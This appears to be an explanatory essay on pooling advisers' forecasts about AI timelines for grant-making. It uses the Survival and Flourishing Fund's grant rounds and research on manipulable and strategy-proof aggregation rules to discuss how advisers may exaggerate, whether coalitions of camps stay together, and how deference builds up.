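| GovAI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |

The Freedom Track provided 97% of the funding recommended for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. It also provided 99% of the funding recommended for PIBBSS, which supports unconventional AI safety research. The average provided 74% of the funding recommended for FAR AI, a more mainstream safety research group, and more than half the money for GovAI, which studies AI policy, and for the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI.

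The 2024 figures weaken the case that delegation funds unusual organisations and averaging funds safe ones. FAR AI got only 10% of its money from the average that year, and most of the rest from the Main Track. Averaging also didn't consistently spread money widely. In 2024, 43 of the 80 grantees received money from the average, and the three largest grants made up 18% of that money. In 2025, 31 of 88 grantees received money from it, and 42% went to FAR AI, GovAI and Tarbell.

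In 2024, three organisations received money through the average but not from any track, although their grants totalled only $194,000. In 2025, no organisation was in that position.

### What a zero from the average means

An applicant can get nothing from the mean recommender even if the recommenders' average opinion of it is high. Suppose the funder in the small example adds a mean recommender with $300,000, which takes its turn after Ann and Ben. At the start, the average value of a dollar is 5 for all three applicants. But Ann keeps adding money to the fast programme and Ben to the slow one, which lowers the value of the next dollar to each. The mean recommender's whole $300,000 therefore goes to the steady programme, and a table of the results would show zero from the mean for the fast programme.

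MIRI's zero could have a similar explanation, since the Freedom Track was already giving it $1.56 million. Another possible reason is that two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. If they stayed out of evaluating it, as one would expect, the average may have excluded the two recommenders most likely to favour MIRI.

The order of turns can also change who pays. Suppose Ann and Ben both value the steady programme's first $400,000 at 12 per dollar, and any further money at nothing. If they take turns, each pays $200,000, leaving $800,000 each for the fast and slow programmes. If Ann had to spend all her money first, she would pay the full $400,000, leaving $600,000 for the fast programme and $1 million for the slow one. Allocating a small amount each turn keeps this effect small, but the fund's tables still show who paid for a programme, which may not be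 who valued it most.

Matching pledges complicate the comparison further. These are promises to pay a grantee only if it raises money from other donors, and they made up $9.7 million of the 2025 total, including most of the money for MIRI, PIBBSS and FAR AI. Applicants who opted for them got a boost, because the algorithm counted the good that the outside money would do. FAR AI and GovAI both chose a rate of 25 cents for each outside dollar, so FAR AI needed to raise almost $2.9 million to collect its $719,000 pledge. These two may have done well under the average partly because they got credit for other people's donations, although the Effective Institutions Project chose the same rate and got nothing from the average.

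### How much this says about timelines

If recommenders shared the same values and disagreed only about when AI will arrive, averaging their curves would be equivalent to linearly pooling their credences, which gives 45% in the running example. The program's method of equalising influence could change this slightly. For example, if it scaled the curves so that each camp's ideal budget had the same value, the short camp's weight would rise from 50% to 52%.

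The fund's recommenders disagreed about much more than timelines. Their curves also reflected how competent they thought an organisation was, whether they liked its politics, whether someone else would fund it, and how they thought AI risk could be reduced. Two recommenders could both want to fund the AI Futures Project, one because she shares its short timelines and the other because he wants forecasts he can challenge. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, got $1.5 million. Someone with long timelines might favour its work, but so might someone who expects AI to make bioweapons easier to build next year.

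In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), his report on that year's round, Mowshowitz complains that a single number, the value of another dollar, had to reflect many conflicting considerations. He saw no way to avoid this without making the process even more complicated. A funder would therefore still have to ask advisers for their credences separately.

No one has published data on whether the grants favoured by the average did more good than those favoured by individual recommenders. A funder could start to test this by saving everyone's curves and running the program twice, once with delegation only and once with the average only. It could then follow the organisations that only one of the runs would have funded. With a few dozen grants a year, a clear answer would still take a long time.

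### Bad curves in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept its Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks for 2026 and expected to distribute $20–40 million, with recommendations due in September. Its plan lists twelve human recommenders and doesn't mention a synthetic mean. This omission doesn't prove that the fund dropped the mean, which was part of the calculation and never had its own track. The 2025 table appears to be the latest public breakdown of grants by route.

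The fund also added three theme rounds, partly to support work that earlier rounds may have neglected. These covered climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, and each had its own recommenders. A funder worried that neither delegation nor averaging will support slow work on nuclear risk could reserve money for it in the same way.

One of the 2026 recommenders criticised the process in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), though he guessed that it achieves more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. His most relevant complaint was that some recommenders drew curves that clearly misstated their beliefs. An experienced colleague had initially drawn every curve to give no value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant, and changed some of them after the critic objected. Another recommender from that round, who thought he might be the colleague in question,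 said the choice made more sense in context but endorsed the criticism.

Averaging can reduce the effect of such mistakes. Suppose Ann accidentally draws her curve for the fast programme so that it drops to zero after $500,000. With delegation, the rest of her money goes to the steady programme and the fast programme loses $500,000. With averaging, the fast programme loses only $167,000, as its grant falls from $667,000 to $500,000. But if most recommenders misunderstand the software in the same way, the average will be wrong too.

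Mistakes like this are more likely when people are rushed. The organisers replied that recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but form opinions on only 50. A recommender who spent all of the promised 30 hours on those 50 would have 36 minutes for each. Mowshowitz thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, though he still viewed it positively overall.

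A round also takes six to eight months, which is a serious delay for a recommender who thinks there may be only a few years left. The fund partly deals with this by letting trusted individuals approve urgent grants in advance. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026.

### Averaging inside a committee

A grant committee can average scores instead of curves. Its members mark each proposal out of ten, and the committee funds those with the highest averages until the money runs out. This is much quicker, but a score doesn't show how fast the value of extra money falls.

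Suppose Ann and Ben both raise their scores for the steady programme from 5 to 6, and each applicant asks for $1 million. The average scores are then 6 for the steady programme and 5 for each of the others. The committee would fund the steady programme in full, then have to choose between the fast and slow programmes for its second million. Averaging the curves, which still fall to zero at $2 million, would give the steady programme about $820,000 and the others about $590,000 each. Scores work better than curves when a project can't go ahead without a fixed sum.

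A funder can also average within groups and delegate between them. Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process software, launched a new platform for several funders in 2026. He explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that a fund can keep its own decision process and enter the result as a single ranked list. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports work on AI risk, joined the first round with about $2 million. When two participants want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, so it doesn't matter who goes first. Participants with budgets of $3 million and $1 million would pay $75,000 and $25,000 of the first $100,000.

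Timeline camps could use the same arrangement. The members of each camp would average their curves, which should be fairly easy because they mostly agree, and the camp would then spend its share of the budget as a single recommender. To avoid the problem in the small example, the funder could allocate part of the money using the average of the two camps' curves. If it allocated $300,000 of the $2 million this way and split the rest evenly between the camps, the steady programme would get $300,000, and Ann and Ben would each value the whole budget at about 8.1 instead of 7.5.

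## Which method keeps advisers honest and the coalition together?

So far we have assumed that the camps report their true credences, but advisers who know how the funder will use their numbers may have a reason to change them.

Suppose the funder averages the two camps' credences with equal weights, and the long camp honestly reports 10%. The short camp would like the pooled probability to match its own 80%. Reporting 100% instead of 80% raises the average only from 45% to 55%, but that increases the fast programme's budget from $40 million to $60 million. By the short camp's estimate, the $100 million then does 7.46 units of good instead of 6.61.

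The long camp can predict this, so it reports 0%. The pooled forecast becomes 50% and each programme gets $50 million, the same as with separate budgets. Neither camp can then do better by changing only its own report. Compared with honest averaging, the short camp still gains, going from 6.61 to 7.07, and the long camp loses, dropping from 7.60 to 7.07.

In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) show that when two equally weighted advisers share the same values and exaggerate freely, the pooled probability is the median of 50% and the advisers' two true credences. If the short camp believed 40% and the long camp 10%, the short camp would say 80%, the long camp would say 0%, and the pooled probability would be 40%, as the short camp wanted. Separate budgets also gave the short camp its ideal split in that case.

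The results match because Chambers and colleagues use logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of a programme's budget adds the same amount of good. The best share of the budget for a programme then equals its probability, so an adviser with half the weight who reports 100% sends half the money to the fast programme, just as she would with her own account. The running example uses square roots, but the outcome is the same with two equal camps and two programmes.

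With more advisers, exaggeration can wipe out a minority's influence. Suppose one adviser believes 80% and nine believe 10%. If all ten report honestly, the average is 17% and the fast programme gets $4 million. If everyone exaggerates, the one says 100%, the nine say 0%, and the average falls to 10%, so the fast programme gets about $1 million.

With three periods, exaggeration can hurt everyone. Suppose one camp splits its probability evenly between the early and middle periods, and the other splits its probability evenly between the middle and late periods. Averaging their honest forecasts gives the middle period 50%. But each camp knows the other will support the middle period, so it shifts some of its reported probability to the period that only it believes in. Chambers and colleagues find that, under logarithmic returns, the pooled forecast then gives each period a third, although both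 camps would prefer the honest result.

Their model assumes that advisers know one another's beliefs and the funder doesn't, which is plausible for colleagues who have argued for years. Few advisers would sign their name to a forecast of 100%, but one could easily round 80% up to 90%. That would move $10 million and be almost impossible to detect.

The logarithmic pool is much easier to exploit. If the long camp reports its true forecast of 10%, the short camp can report 99.3%, or odds of 144 to 1. The geometric mean of 144 and 1/9 is 4, so the pool is 80% and the short camp gets its ideal budget of $94 million for the fast programme. A report of 0% forces the pool to 0%, unless the other camp reports 100%, in which case the formula is undefined. If the funder refused reports outside 1% to 99%, the camps would report 1% and 99%, and the pool would be 50% again.

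### Medians

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting. The median is the classic example. Suppose three advisers honestly say 10%, 50% and 80%, and the funder uses the middle number. The adviser who says 80% would gain nothing by saying 100%, because the median would still be 50%. If she said 30%, the median would fall to 30%, which is further from what she wants.

With two camps there is no middle report, so the funder has to add one. The economist Hervé Moulin called such fixed, made-up votes phantoms. His 1980 theorem covers people who each have a favourite point on a line and like other points less the further they are from it on either side. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) applies the theorem to budgets. With two programmes, the only continuous rules that treat everyone alike and never reward lying take the median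 of the n real votes and n + 1 phantoms.

They also show that only evenly spaced phantoms make the rule proportional, meaning that if six of ten advisers want everything in the fast programme and four want everything in the slow one, the money splits 60:40. For two camps, the phantoms are at 0%, 50% and 100%. The first and last cancel out, so the rule takes the median of the camps' two proposals and 50%. In the running example, the camps propose $94 million and $1 million for the fast programme, so it gets $50 million.

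So the strategy-proof rule leads to the same budget as the averages that the camps exploited. It lets the funder learn the camps' true credences, but ignores how far those credences lie from the median. If the short camp honestly reported 52% and the long camp 1%, the average would be about 27% and would put $12 million into the fast programme, while the median would still be 50%. If the average is right, using the median loses nearly 10% of the attainable value.

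The funder can move the middle phantom to its own best guess. If that guess is 30%, the result is 30% whenever one camp's forecast is higher and the other's is lower. The camps' forecasts change the budget only when both are on the same side of the funder's guess. This is strategy-proof, but a funder whose guess is good enough to use as the phantom has less need of advisers.

Chambers and colleagues give a quick test that any strategy-proof rule must pass. If advisers move their credences towards the group's result, the result must not change. Medians pass this test, but linear pools fail it, so a camp can lose funding by accepting the pooled forecast. If the short camp came to accept the pooled 45%, the pool would fall to 27.5% and the fast programme's budget would fall from $40 million to $13 million.

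### Dates and several programmes

Honesty is harder to guarantee when the funder needs more than one probability. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) defines a rule as manipulable if an adviser can ever move the group's probability for some claim towards her own by misreporting. It proves that every rule that preserves unanimous forecasts either is manipulable or always adopts the same adviser's forecasts, except when there is only a single yes-or-no question.

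The proof starts with a rule that nobody can manipulate. Under such a rule, the group's probability for a claim can depend only on the advisers' probabilities for that claim. By the older theorem mentioned earlier, only linear pools have this property and also preserve unanimous forecasts. But any adviser can manipulate a linear pool by overstating their view, unless one adviser has all the weight.

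This result is about what advisers could do, whether or not they would want to, so a rule can still work if the funder knows something about their aims. *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) considers ordered outcomes, such as dates, and advisers who care about the chance that something happens before a threshold. Its solution is to take a median separately for each threshold, such as the chance of arrival by 2028 and the chance by 2029.

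When applied to timelines, the proportional version of the rule can exclude dates that both camps consider possible. Suppose, as before, that the short camp gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2030 and the long camp gives 50% by 2050, and that the short camp's figure is higher for every date. With equal weights, the rule takes the median of the two camps' figures and 50%. The combined timeline therefore follows the short camp until 2030, stays at 50% until 2050, and then follows the long camp. It gives no chance of arrival between 2030 and 2050, so a programme designed for the 2030s would get nothing, although both camps think it might be needed. Another of the paper's rules avoids the gap by adopting one camp's timeline outright.

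A funder can also ask for budgets instead of probabilities. With three or more programmes, the median shares may not add up to the whole budget. Freeman and colleagues solve this by moving the phantoms. For two camps, their rule takes the median of five shares for each programme: the camps' two proposals and phantoms at 0, t and 2t. It raises t until the medians add up to 100%.

Suppose one camp proposes $50 million each for an early and a middle programme, and the other proposes $50 million each for the middle programme and a late one. At t = 25%, the medians are $25 million, $50 million and $25 million. These match the honest average, so the rule prevents the loss that exaggeration caused in the three-period example.

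The rule has its own weakness when the camps mostly agree. Suppose both want $80 million for a steady programme, but one wants the remaining $20 million for a fast programme and the other wants it for a slow one. The rule stops at t = 30% and gives the steady programme only $60 million, with $20 million each for the fast and slow programmes. Both camps would prefer $80 million for the steady programme and $10 million for each of the other two.

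Another rule in the same family does choose that budget, because it minimises the total distance from everyone's proposals. But it neglects minorities. If 100 people want all the money in one programme and 99 want it all in another, the second programme gets nothing. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that no rule can be truthful, Pareto-optimal and proportional at once.

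They also calculate how much proportionality can lower a budget's score, which is the amount of money that goes where each person wanted it, added up over everyone. With n people, the best proportional rule can fall short of the maximum score by a factor of n / (2√n − 1). In the worst case, that is a loss of about 9% for two camps and 47% for ten separate advisers. So a funder that wants a proportional rule does better to treat its advisers as a few camps.

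Researchers have had little success finding better truthful rules. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found truthful rules outside the moving-phantom family, but proved that the family's limits on fairness apply to every truthful rule that is continuous and treats all people alike and all programmes alike.

The guarantee of honesty also assumes that each adviser judges a budget only by how many dollars are out of place, so that $5 million too little for pandemic detectors is as bad as $5 million too little for arms control. According to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022), moving phantoms stop being strategy-proof under more general preferences. The assumption isn't needed with two programmes, but it fails in the running example once there are three, because with square-root returns, taking $5 million from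 a small programme does more harm than taking it from a large one.

Separate budgets seem to avoid the reporting problem because each camp spends its own money. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (Becker, Fries and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement and shows how to compute a division that no camp would want to change by moving its own share. But if the funder asks for each camp's ideal budget and has software do the spending, the camps may again have a reason to lie. Cembrano and colleagues prove that no rule that always produces such a division can both remove the incentive to lie and stay neutral between programmes.

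Paying advisers for accuracy, the usual alternative, is a weak incentive here. Suppose an adviser earns $10,000 multiplied by one minus her Brier score. If she believes 80% and says 100%, her expected score worsens by only 0.04. The lie costs her $400 on average, but it moves $20 million of the funder's money. Laraki and Varloot rule out payments for events that are far in the future or potentially catastrophic, and transformative AI may be both.

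### How camps can exploit a bargain

Bargaining over credences rewards exaggeration, just as averaging them does. Under the Nash solution with equal weights and no spending if the talks fail, the fast programme gets $43 million when both camps report honest credences. It gets $56 million if only the short camp claims to be certain, and $50 million if both camps do, the same amount that exaggeration produced under the linear pool.

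A camp can also gain influence by splitting in two. If the funder gives every camp an equal budget and the long camp divides into two groups with identical views, the fast programme's budget falls from $50 million to $33 million. Averaging has the same problem if the funder gives each camp's forecast equal weight. The split then lowers the pooled forecast from 45% to 33% and the fast programme's budget from $40 million to $20 million.

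The short camp could respond by splitting too, and the splitting would continue until every adviser was a separate camp. Advisers would then gain influence by getting more friends hired. Fixing the weight of each view removes the incentive to split, as it did under the Nash solution. But some splits are genuine, for example if half the long camp puts the probability at 5% and the other half at 20%. The funder could test this by asking both groups a dozen questions about next year's AI progress. Groups that give the same answers should probably count as one camp.

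Attaching a budget to a view creates a subtler problem. Suppose the short camp's leader spends $50 million a year and employs 30 people, and new evidence lowers her credence from 80% to 10%. If she says so, the funder has no reason to maintain two camps, and her staff may lose their jobs. She can avoid this without lying if she keeps finding flaws in the evidence.

The funder can reduce the temptation by giving budgets to named people for a fixed term. If the leader keeps her $50 million for three years whatever she believes, she can move it to the slow programme when she changes her mind. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders already have this freedom within each round.

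### When would a camp leave?

A coalition is stable if each camp expects more good from staying than from leaving with whatever money, staff and donors it can take. Because the camps share an aim, each counts the good done by all the money, including what the other camp would spend after a break-up.

Whether the camps keep pooling their spending depends on what a camp could take with it if it left. Under the linear pool, the fast programme gets $40 million, and the short camp values the whole budget at 6.61.

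- If the advisers are employees and the money belongs to one donor, the short camp would leave with nothing. The long camp would then control the $100 million, which the short camp values at only 2.87. It stays.
- If each camp brought in half the donors, the short camp could leave with $50 million and spend it all on the fast programme. It values the result at 7.07, so it leaves.
- If the break-up also wasted 20% of the money, each side would have $40 million to spend. The short camp values that at 6.32, so it stays.

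The cost of breaking up is therefore what holds a pooled budget together. It includes duplicated offices, lost staff and donors who dislike a public quarrel. The short camp stays with the linear pool if a break-up would waste more than about 12.5% of the money. Here are the budgets that both camps would accept if each could leave with half of what remained:

| Share of the money a break-up would waste | Fast-programme budgets that keep both camps |
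|---|---|
| None | $50 million only |
| 10% | $42–56 million |
| 20% | $35–62 million |
| 30% | $28–68 million |

The even split is stable in every row. The Nash solution's $43 million is stable if a break-up would waste 10%, the linear pool's $40 million only if the loss would be somewhat larger, and the logarithmic pool's $31 million only in the last row.

The split needed to keep the coalition together depends on how much each camp's donors contribute. Suppose the short camp's donors provide $70 million of the $100 million, and a break-up would waste 20%. The short camp would then leave unless the fast programme got at least $48 million. Even if the funder had excellent reasons to think the right probability was 45%, the short camp would leave over a budget based on it. To keep the coalition together, the funder would have to treat the short camp's fundraising as if it were evidence about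 AI.

A camp may also threaten to leave even if leaving would make it worse off. With equal donors and a 20% loss, a short camp that threatened to leave over the linear pool would be bluffing, because it values leaving at 6.32 and staying at 6.61. The funder should find out which donors and staff would really go before offering a concession. If threats work, each camp has a reason to cultivate its own donors and keep its own mailing list, which makes a real break-up easier.

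A small concession is often enough to keep the coalition together. If a break-up would waste 10%, raising the fast programme's budget from $40 million to $42 million keeps the short-timelines camp in, and loses only about 0.02% of the attainable value if the 45% figure is right.

### What experiments suggest

The closest experimental evidence comes from psychology laboratories and city budgets, and no experiment involves camps that disagree on AI timelines. The stakes in the laboratories and cities are smaller, and participants usually can't leave and take the money with them.

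People care about being heard even when it makes no difference to the result. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work goal. Some students could comment before the experimenters set the goal, some could comment only once it was too late to change it, and some could not comment at all. Those who commented beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who commented too late still rated it fairer than those who never commented did.

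This is mildly encouraging for a funder that pools forecasts. A camp that loses $10 million when forecasts are averaged may accept the loss more readily if it has had a proper hearing. But the students had nowhere else to go, so the experiment can't show whether a hearing would keep a camp with its own donors in the coalition.

Negotiators often miss good deals. In 1996, Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec reviewed 32 experiments in which the two sides wanted the same thing on at least one issue. The negotiators failed to notice this about half the time, and about a fifth of the time they settled on an outcome that both sides liked less than another available one. Timeline camps could likewise overlook a steady programme that both quite like. The funder can guard against this by privately asking each camp to value every programme, then pointing out where they agree.

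Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, offers evidence about proportional shares. Freeman and colleagues report that more than 3,000 cities have used it. In many of these votes, each resident approves a few projects and the city funds the most popular ones until the money runs out, so a large minority can end up with none of its projects funded.

The Method of Equal Shares instead gives every voter an equal part of the budget. It funds a project if the project's supporters can jointly pay for it from their parts, splitting the cost as evenly as possible. When the Swiss city of Aarau used this method in 2023 to distribute 50,000 francs, it funded 17 projects, compared with seven under the usual rule. In a later experiment with a fictional city budget, Joshua Yang and colleagues found that participants considered Equal Shares fairer than the usual rule.

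That supports the idea that people see proportional shares as legitimate. It is weaker evidence that the money does more good, because a rule can fund more projects by choosing cheaper ones. Also, a resident who wants a playground isn't making a forecast that could turn out to be wrong. City voters have a claim to a share of the budget because they live there, whereas a funder's advisers are there to help it spend well.

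### Deference or entrenchment?

In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo (2022) worries about cycles in which everyone defers to opinions that others formed by deferring. He thinks separate budgets help because, if nobody calculates an overall credence, people have more reason to develop their own views, which others can then draw on.

For example, suppose the funder publishes the equal-weight pool every year, and each camp moves halfway from its own credence to the published figure. The gap shrinks from 70 percentage points to 35, then 17.5, then about 9. After three years, the camps' credences are 49% and 41%, and a newcomer might take their near-agreement for strong evidence. The average is still 45% and nobody has learned anything about AI, but the funder can no longer see how wide the original disagreement was.

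If only one camp defers, the pooled average moves too. Suppose the short camp always says 80% while the long camp moves halfway to the pooled average each year. After five years, the long camp says 63% and the pooled average is 72%. The fast programme's budget has risen from $40 million to $87 million because only the long camp deferred.

Timeline forecasters do seem to defer a lot. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who gave timelines had worked out their own view. He thought people were treating one another's forecasts as independent when all their knowledge might come from the same ten or so people. That same month, 91 users of two online forums answered a survey about whose timelines they deferred to. They most often named themselves and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. The respondents chose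 to take part, so they may not be typical, and the field has grown since.

But a funder can pool forecasts without feeding such a cycle. It can collect them privately, ask each adviser what she would think if she ignored everyone else's conclusions, and keep the answers. Some forecasters already do something like this. One who commented on Ord's essay said he usually gives probabilities close to those he would give without deferring to others, to avoid a cascade.

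Permanent budgets cause the opposite problem. Each camp has staff, grantees and perhaps donors who depend on its view staying distinct, and it hires people who already agree with it. The long-timelines camp gains little by pointing out a weakness in its own case, because the other side might use it against them when shares are next discussed. Ngo wants worldviews to stay separate so that people can learn from them, but people can only do that if the camps keep talking and sometimes change their minds.

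Ngo also concedes that the best possible negotiation would require delegates to understand one another very well, and dividing the budget was meant to avoid that work. Delegates who did understand one another might use threats, or choose which decisions to fight over by predicting what the others would do. He still expects simple negotiations over a handful of decisions to work if people act in good faith.

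It is reasonable to assume good faith among colleagues who share an aim, but a funder makes more than a handful of decisions. Suppose it needs one laboratory and can rent it for ten years for $6 million, or for five years for $4 million with an option to renew at the same price. If early AI would make the laboratory useless, the short camp expects the shorter lease to cost $4.8 million in total, and the long camp expects $7.6 million. The camps can't divide the laboratory between them. With a shared forecast of a 45% chance of early AI, the expected cost is $6.2 million, so the funder can choose the ten-year lease without holding a meeting. It can use the same forecast to decide how long to make staff contracts and how much money to keep in reserve.

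The funder can therefore use both approaches. It could give named advisers control of some of the grant money for a fixed term, and use its own pooled forecast for decisions it can't divide. When it publishes that forecast, it should include each camp's original number, with the date and the sources the camp relied on, so that readers who defer to the forecast can see how much the camps disagree.
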